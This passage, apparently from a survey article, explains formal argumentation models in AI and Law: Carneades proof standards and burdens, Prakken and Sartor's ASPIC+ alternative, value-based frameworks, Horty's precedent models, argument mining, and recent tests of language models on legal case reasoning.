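The graph must be *acyclic*, meaning no chain of arguments may lead from a statement back to itself. This guarantees that the procedure ends, and with the 2007 proof standards it always gives exactly one answer. Two arguments with opposite conclusions don't create a cycle, because they are arguments for and against the same statement. The restriction does rule out two arguments that each establish an exception to the other, a case Gordon and colleagues left for later work.

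The 2007 version of Carneades has three proof standards. A statement meets *scintilla of evidence* if there is at least one applicable argument for it. *Best argument* requires an applicable argument for the statement that has priority over every applicable argument against it. *Dialectical validity* requires an applicable argument for the statement and none against it. Gordon and colleagues state that they do not claim any of these adequately models a legal standard.

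### Weights and thresholds

In *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, Gordon and Walton restate definitions from 2009 that come closer to the law. These definitions keep the scintilla of evidence standard and add three standards that use numerical weights. Let *pro* be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a statement, and *con* the weight of the strongest one against it, or zero if there is none. The statement must have at least one applicable argument in its favour.

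- *Preponderance of the evidence*: pro > con.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: preponderance, and also pro > α and pro − con > β.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: clear and convincing evidence, and also con < γ.

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and come from the *audience*, which in a trial is the judge or jury. The thresholds α, β and γ come from the rules of the proceeding, and Gordon and Walton give no values for them. Someone must therefore judge how strong a piece of evidence is before the model can be used to work out what follows.

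Gordon and Walton do not treat the weights as probabilities, because courts rarely have the statistics that probability theory needs and arguments about the same event are seldom independent. They also do not add weights together, because of this lack of independence. Two witnesses who agree count for no more than the stronger one, unless the audience weighs their joint testimony as a single argument. Their agreement may even weaken the testimony if they belong to a group whose members tend to confirm one another's false statements.

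### An insane party to a contract

Suppose a plaintiff wants to enforce a contract, and the evidence on whether the defendant was insane when accepting the offer is evenly balanced. Bench-Capon and colleagues use this case to show a difficulty for Dung's frameworks. There are three arguments:

- P1: there is a contract, because of the offer and acceptance, assuming that no exception applies.
- O1: an exception applies, because the defendant was insane.
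- P2: the defendant was not insane.

O1 defeats P1, while O1 and P2 defeat each other. The grounded extension is empty, and there are two preferred extensions, {P1, P2} and {O1}, so the framework leaves the contract undecided. But under Dutch and Italian law the plaintiff wins, because the defendant had the burden of persuasion on insanity and did not meet it.

In Carneades, insanity is an exception to the argument for the contract, and its proof standard is preponderance of the evidence. If each side's evidence has weight 0.5, insanity is not acceptable, because the evidence for it must outweigh the evidence against it. "The defendant was sane" is not acceptable either, but the argument for the contract does not require it as a premise. The exception therefore fails, and the argument for the contract is applicable. Since there is no argument against the contract, the plaintiff wins.

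Some logicians dislike this way of handling unresolved conflicts. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta used similar examples to argue that a "zombie" argument, one that is neither accepted nor defeated, should still cast doubt on others. Gordon and colleagues answer that the burden of proof has already resolved the conflict, because the party who had to prove the point has failed to do so. This answer is persuasive for a court but gives less guidance where nobody has assigned a burden.

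### A killing in self-defence

A murder trial is harder to model because the burdens on self-defence fall on different parties. In the prosecution's argument, the killing and the intent are ordinary premises and self-defence is an exception. Any applicable argument for self-defence satisfies the scintilla standard and so meets the accused's burden of production. Gordon and Walton then replace the exception with an ordinary premise, "there was no self-defence", which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

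Suppose the jury gives the prosecution's best argument for that premise a weight of 0.8 and the best argument against it 0.3. Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. The premise meets the preponderance standard because 0.8 > 0.3. It also meets the clear and convincing standard, because 0.8 exceeds α and the difference between the weights, 0.5, exceeds β. But it is not proved beyond reasonable doubt, because 0.3 is not below γ, so the argument for murder fails and the court must acquit.

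Stronger evidence for the prosecution would not change this. Even if that evidence had a weight of 1, the accused's 0.3 would still be above the threshold for reasonable doubt, so the prosecution has to weaken the accused's evidence. The outcome also depends on the exception having become a premise. If self-defence had remained an exception under the same standard, it would have failed with 0.3 against 0.8, and the court would have convicted.

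In a civil suit over the same death, the defendant would have to prove self-defence by a preponderance of the evidence and would lose. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in a criminal court but later lost a civil case.

### Prakken and Sartor's objection

Prakken co-wrote the 2007 paper but later criticised how Carneades treats burdens. *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (Prakken and Sartor, 2011) argued that the law first assigns a burden to one side and only then determines the standard that side must meet. In Carneades, every statement has a standard, and the burden of persuasion for a statement is met if the statement is acceptable at the end. So if self-defence is acceptable at the end of a murder trial, the accused counts as having met a burden of persuasion that the law does not place on him.

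This problem can also affect the verdict. Carneades can reach the right verdict in both cases above, but Prakken and Sartor found another case in which it reaches the wrong one. Suppose the prosecution discredits the only witness to self-defence and offers no evidence of its own on the point. The argument for self-defence fails, and the court should convict. But "there was no self-defence" is now an ordinary premise with no argument in its favour, so the murder charge fails. The user could turn the premise back into an exception, but would then be doing the legal reasoning that the model should represent.

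Their alternative keeps ASPIC+ and changes when a rebutting attack succeeds. The party making the main claim has a *default burden*, which normally extends to whatever supports that claim. The law can also place an *inverted burden* on the other party for a particular point. If a party fails to meet a default burden, the statement remains unproven, but if a party fails to meet an inverted burden, its opposite counts as established. Leaving aside some further thresholds, argument A successfully rebuts argument B under these conditions:

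- If A's conclusion has an inverted burden, A's weight must exceed B's by more than β.
- If it has a default burden, A's weight must at least equal B's.
- If it has no burden, A's weight plus β must at least equal B's.

Here β is 0 for preponderance, and Prakken and Sartor use 0.8 for reasonable doubt. In the contract case, the defendant has an inverted burden on insanity. With equal weights, P2 defeats O1 but O1 does not defeat P2, so P1 and P2 are both in the grounded extension and the plaintiff wins.

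Suppose that, on the issue of self-defence, the prosecution's argument weighs 0.7 and the accused's 0.3. The prosecution's attack succeeds because 0.7 exceeds 0.3, and the accused's succeeds because 0.3 + 0.8 exceeds 0.7. The two arguments defeat each other, so the court cannot convict. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, only the prosecution's attack succeeds. The prosecution can also win by defeating a premise of the argument for self-defence, without showing that the accused did not act in self-defence.

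This solves the problem of the discredited witness, but Prakken and Sartor described only informally how burdens pass from one statement to another and left the formal rules for later. They also had not checked whether the new definition of defeat preserves the consistency and closure results for ASPIC+.

According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, the two instead used ASPIC+ in 2023 to divide a case into subproblems, each of which can have its own method of reasoning. Upper-level rules determine who must prove what, while a separate module, which could use Bayesian probability, assesses the evidence. This separates burdens of proof from standards of proof more clearly than either earlier model, although the evidence module still needs a source for its numbers.

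### Translations and later versions

Carneades does not build a Dung framework, and Prakken at first conjectured that translating its core into one would require changing Dung's notion of acceptability. Gordon saw the mismatch as a reason to doubt that Dung's frameworks suit dialogues. In 2010 Gerhard Brewka and Gordon translated Carneades into *abstract dialectical frameworks*, which generalise Dung's model by giving each node its own condition for acceptance. This suits them to modelling proof standards. But in 2011 Bas van Gijzel and Prakken translated Carneades into Dung's own frameworks by way of ASPIC+. The result has only one extension under each of Dung's definitions. Neither translation answers the objection about burdens, since both reproduce the way Carneades handles burdens.

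Gordon and colleagues wrote the first Carneades program in the language Scheme. It computed which statements were acceptable and drew the argument graphs. By 2013 Carneades had a web-based version with a tool for visualising arguments. Gordon and Walton presented a more expressive version of the model in 2016, with a new treatment of accrual. Prakken saw shortcomings in it, which were one reason for his 2019 paper on accrual.

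## What argumentation research took from AI and Law, and how the models perform

The models described so far need someone to supply the priorities between rules or the weights of arguments. Courts usually justify such preferences by citing an earlier decision or the purpose a decision would serve. AI and Law researchers found ways to represent both kinds of justification, and some of their methods spread to computational argumentation, the general study of how machines construct and compare arguments.

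### Foxes, ducks and fish

Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built CATO, a successor to HYPO, to teach law students to distinguish cases. It describes each case by its *factors*, which are fact patterns that favour one side. At ICAIL in 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner objected that comparing factors leaves out why they matter. A factor favours a decision because deciding that way serves some purpose, and when factors conflict, the court has to choose between purposes.

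Bench-Capon and colleagues illustrate the objection with three old cases about wild animals:

- In *Pierson*, the plaintiff was hunting a fox for sport on open land when the defendant killed it and carried it off. The defendant won.
- In *Keeble*, the plaintiff had put a decoy on his own pond to catch ducks for sale, and the defendant scared the ducks away with a gun just to damage the business. The plaintiff won.
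- In *Young*, both parties were fishing for a living in the open sea. Just before the plaintiff closed his net, the defendant came in and caught the fish. The defendant won.

Suppose *Young* is still undecided. The plaintiff can distinguish *Pierson*, because he was earning his living and the fox hunter was not. The defendant can distinguish *Keeble*, because this plaintiff was not on his own land and the defendant was earning a living too. If we compare only factors, neither precedent settles the case.

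In 2002 Trevor Bench-Capon analysed the cases with three values: economic benefit, protection of property and legal certainty. Deciding for someone who hunts for a living promotes economic benefit, and deciding for someone who hunts on his own land promotes protection of property. Deciding against someone who has not yet caught the animal promotes certainty. In *Pierson*, certainty favoured the defendant and no value favoured the plaintiff. In *Keeble*, economic benefit and protection of property together outweighed certainty. In *Young*, a decision for either fisherman promotes economic benefit, but only a decision for the defendant also promotes certainty, so the defendant should win however we rank the values.

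*Keeble* would matter in a later case where property and economic benefit again conflicted with certainty, because it shows which side prevails. The analysis fits all three decisions, but Bench-Capon knew the outcomes when he chose the values, so the fit is weak evidence that judges reason this way.

### Value-based frameworks

In 2003 Bench-Capon added values to Dung's abstract frameworks. A *value-based argumentation framework* attaches one value to each argument and ranks the values. An attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. Two people who rank the values differently can therefore reach different conclusions from the same arguments.

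*Keeble* yields three arguments:

- K1: the plaintiff owns the ducks because he was hunting on his own land (property).
- K2: the plaintiff owns the ducks because he was hunting for a living (economic benefit).
- K3: the plaintiff does not own the ducks because he had not caught them (certainty).

K3 and K1 attack each other, as do K3 and K2. If certainty ranks highest, only K3 survives. If property ranks above certainty, and certainty above economic benefit, K1 defeats K3, which reinstates K2, and the plaintiff wins. So he wins whenever *either* of his values outranks certainty. The framework cannot express the more cautious reading of *Keeble*, in which property and economic benefit outweigh certainty only in combination. Bench-Capon and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not deal naturally with several values on the same side.

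Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon combined these frameworks with an argument scheme for *practical reasoning*, or reasoning about what to do. A person using the scheme argues that someone should perform an action in the current circumstances to bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal and promote a value. Its critical questions include whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated effect, and whether a side effect would harm some other value.

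Nothing in this scheme is specific to law. The website Parmenides used it to present government proposals to the public, and visitors could say exactly which step they disagreed with. But the scheme mixes questions of fact with questions of value. For example, whether speed cameras reduce road deaths is a factual question, and ranking safety above privacy should not help anyone win that argument. Later work therefore split the scheme into separate steps within ASPIC+, so that values count only where the parties disagree about what to do.

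### When a precedent forces a decision

In 1998 Prakken and Sartor proposed representing a precedent as two conflicting rules and a priority. Under one rule, all the factors for the plaintiff together justify a decision for the plaintiff, and under the other, all the factors for the defendant together justify a decision for the defendant. The outcome of the case shows which rule has priority. From 2011, John Horty developed this idea into a test of when a precedent binds a later court.

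Suppose a court found for the plaintiff in a trade secrets case with three factors. The plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential, both of which favour the plaintiff. The plaintiff had also disclosed the information in negotiations, which favours the defendant. Under Horty's *result model*, this precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff in any new case that has at least the same factors for the plaintiff and no additional factors for the defendant.

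Under his *reason model*, the court can also state that some of the winning factors were enough by themselves. A decision is then forced if the opposite decision would reverse a priority that the precedents have established. The table assumes that the first court relied only on the defendant's knowledge.

| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Same factors, and the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | plaintiff must win | plaintiff must win |
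| Same factors, and competitors could reverse-engineer the information | court is free | court is free |
| Same factors, but the plaintiff took no particular security measures | court is free | plaintiff must win |

Horty later extended the models to dimensions, such as the number of outsiders who learned the secret. If a plaintiff won despite telling 150 outsiders, a plaintiff who told seven must also win, as long as nothing else in the new case is worse for the plaintiff. The reason model was harder to extend, and Horty revised his first version after it gave some counterintuitive results.

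Prakken and Sartor had also wanted to divide precedents by issue, so that a difference on one issue would not stop a court from following the precedent on another. Two groups extended Horty's models in this way in 2023. Bench-Capon objected that such hierarchical models would give incorrect outcomes in some cases, and Prakken and van Woerkom replied in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025).

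Researchers have also used work on precedent outside law, to explain the outputs of machine learning systems. In 2022, Prakken and Rosa Ratsma proposed a method that explains an output by citing a similar past case and then answering objections about how the two cases differ. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that the method will also produce arguments for the system's wrong decisions.

### Arguing about a distinction

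In Horty's result model, a single missing factor can free the court from a precedent. CATO groups factors under broader legal concerns, so the parties can argue about whether the difference matters. Suppose the defendants in a precedent and in the current case both used restricted materials, but only the defendant in the precedent had signed a non-competition agreement. The plaintiff can *downplay* this distinction by pointing out that the current defendant knew the information was confidential, which, like the agreement, supports the conclusion that there was a confidential relationship.

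Prakken and his co-authors formalised CATO's moves in ASPIC+ in a paper that first appeared online in 2013. In simplified form, three defeasible rules cover the example:

- c1: the plaintiff won a precedent that shares factors for the plaintiff with the current case ⇒ the plaintiff should win
- c2: the precedent has a factor for the plaintiff that the current case lacks ⇒ c1 does not apply
- c3: the current case has another factor that can replace the missing one ⇒ c2 does not apply

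The argument from c2 undercuts the argument from the precedent, and the argument from c3 undercuts the argument from c2. The grounded extension therefore supports a decision for the plaintiff. Without a replacement factor, the distinction would stand and the precedent would not help the plaintiff.

### Argument mining

All these methods assume that someone has already found the arguments or factors in a text. *Argument mining* is the attempt to find arguments automatically, and according to Bench-Capon and colleagues the idea began in AI and Law. From 2003, Claire Grover and Ben Hachey trained programs to classify sentences in House of Lords judgments by their role, such as stating a fact or refuting a claim. With seven roles, the programs reached F-scores of 55–60%. An F-score combines the proportion of a program's labels that are correct with the proportion of relevant items that it finds.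 By 2011 Raquel Mochales and Marie-Francine Moens had reached about 70% for recognising premises and conclusions. Working out how the premises and conclusions fit together was harder, and accuracy was about 60%.

Liao, Li and Chen (2026), in *Structural Dilemmas and Developmental Pathways of Legal Argument Mining*, report that current systems identify premises and conclusions fairly accurately but do worse on exceptions and on relations of support and attack. ASPIC+ and Carneades depend on this information. In one comparison they cite, large language models were worse at recognising fine-grained types of legal argument than RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model whose F-score was only 41.3%. Liao and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a shared representation that is rich enough for legal theory and simple enough to compute with, which better language models alone would not provide.

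### How much came from law

Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that AI and Law significantly influenced computational argumentation and was also influenced by it. They are not neutral judges, since they helped create several of the methods they discuss. Still, their claim about the influence of AI and Law is convincing for value-based frameworks and early argument mining, where one can trace a method from legal cases to general use.

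Most of the basic tools for evaluating arguments came from outside AI and Law. *Before and after Dung*, a history of argumentation in the field, describes the work before Dung as fragmented. Programs generated arguments in many different ways, usually left users to decide which were convincing, and were difficult to compare. Dung's frameworks gave researchers a common way to relate these programs.

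The philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction between rebutting and undercutting, and the general theory of argument schemes came largely from Walton. However, Prakken (2006), in *AI & Law, Logic and Argument Schemes*, argued that much of AI and Law had used schemes without calling them that. On this account, law contributed worked examples and difficult problems, and most of the concepts that made the solutions usable in other fields came from philosophy and general AI.

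The COMMA conference (Computational Models of Argument), founded in 2006, gave researchers a place to study argumentation without tying it to law or any other application. Its founding shows that argumentation had become a field of its own, but it is weaker evidence that AI and Law influenced that field, since we can learn little from it about where the field's methods came from.

### Accuracy with and without hand-entered factors

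The best-known early test of prediction used Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley developed from CATO. IBP divides a trade secrets case into issues, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, it normally predicts that side will win the issue. Otherwise it retrieves precedents that share those factors. If their outcomes differ, it hypothesises that the side with more wins will prevail, and tests this by trying to explain away the precedents that side lost. Finally, it combines its predictions on the issues into one for the whole case.

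IBP predicted the outcome correctly in 92% of cases and beat eleven other prediction methods, but people had identified the factors by hand. In 2009, Ashley and Brüninghaus reported that accuracy fell to 64% in a version that extracted the factors from text automatically, so classifying the facts was evidently a large part of the problem.

A more recent method, ANGELIC, turns a body of case law into an abstract dialectical framework. These frameworks generalise Dung's model, and Brewka and Gordon translated Carneades into them. The nodes range from basic factors to the issues that decide the case. In *Relating the ANGELIC Methodology and ASPIC+*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that each node has an ordered list of tests followed by a default, which reflects the burden of proof. They match the tests to ASPIC+ rules and their order to priorities.

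This comparison suggests another reason why undercutting attacks succeed in ASPIC+ regardless of preferences. Whoever writes an exception into a rule has already decided that the exception prevails, so no choice remains. The drawback of a fixed order is that the parties cannot argue about priorities, as they can in Prakken and Sartor's logic. Atkinson and Bench-Capon left arguments about priorities for future work.

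In 2023 Joe Collenette and colleagues published an ANGELIC model of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They tested it on forty cases from the European Court of Human Rights and reported a 97% success rate, or about one error. The program also explained its conclusions. But people again had to identify the factors, so the figure does not cover that step, where IBP lost 28 percentage points. Experiments using language models to identify factors have been encouraging, though Bench-Capon and colleagues consider it unproven that the models can become accurate enough.

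### Fraud reports to the Dutch police

The Dutch police use argumentation software to handle citizens' reports of online trade fraud, such as web shops that take payment and deliver nothing. Language processing extracts basic facts from a report, and an argumentation model determines whether these facts support a conclusion of possible fraud. The system can request missing information that bears on the conclusion, and it recommends filing an official report only if fraud is possible. Another police project classifies suspicious web shops using a version of Horty's model that can handle missing facts and inconsistent precedents.

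Bench-Capon and colleagues write that the police use these applications at scale, but they give no figures for the number of reports or the error rate. One of them, Floris Bex, helped develop the applications. Regular use suggests that argumentation models are practical for a narrow, recurring question. It is weaker evidence that they would work in contested trials, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) still lists empirical validation in judicial settings as an open challenge.

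### Adding language models

Language models can now read a case description directly, so researchers have begun to ask what the formal models still add. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave language models tasks based on CATO. Each item contained the factor hierarchy, a current case and a precedent, with four factors in each case. A conventional program worked out the correct answers from formal rules. The language models were good at listing simple differences between the cases. The hardest task was to find every *significant* distinction, a difference that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. Their accuracy on this task ranged from 11% to 34% over 253 items.

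The scoring was strict, since one missing factor made the whole answer wrong. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. Even so, once the factors are known, a program that applies CATO's rules costs less to run and is more reliable for this step.

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tested this division of labour on invented credit card applications. Language models first determined which past cases were relevant and which factors they shared with the new application. A Dung framework then determined the outcome. In this framework, a past case attacks a less specific case with the opposite outcome. Suppose the bank approves applications by default but once rejected someone with a limited credit history. That rejection defeats the default for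 a new applicant with the same problem, unless a more specific approval also applies.

The baseline was a single prompt containing the new case and all the past ones. The combined system did better than this baseline when the new application had many factors, and worse when it had few. The test favoured the formal part, because the correct answer was defined as the one the argumentation framework would give if it had the right factors. The test therefore shows that language models have trouble imitating the framework on complicated cases, not that the framework makes better decisions.

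Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, used questions with independent answers. They built a courtroom version of GPT-5-mini using HYPO's three-step exchange, with one copy of the model arguing for "yes", another arguing for "no" and a third acting as judge. On 1,250 yes/no questions, most of them from legal benchmarks, its answers differed significantly from those of a single call to the same model, but it did not perform significantly better overall. When the two disagreed, the courtroom version was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than the single call. The exchange may still be useful for setting out both sides. Steging and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Li Zhang and Ashley found advantages for multiple agents in writing three-step arguments.

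Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open language models. They had language models write thousands of short passages, each illustrating a factor, and then fed these passages to the three models. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal activity whether a passage contained a given factor, but so could a classifier that used only the passage's words and word pairs. The models therefore contain the information, but the experiment does not separate the legal concept from the wording that usually expresses it.

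Other projects use argumentation mainly to let people challenge a model's answer. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application in which a language model generates arguments for and against a claim, and a formal method calculates the result from their strengths. Users can see which arguments produced the result and contest them. *Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to law, with teams of language model agents.

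A related problem is how persuadable language models are when used as legal decision tools. A paper by Suttle and Lillis in the proceedings of the 2026 ICAIL conference in Singapore examines this, as does *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). Persuadability matters in any simulated courtroom where agents argue before a judge, because a judge that gives way to the more persuasive speaker could change a correct first answer to a wrong one.
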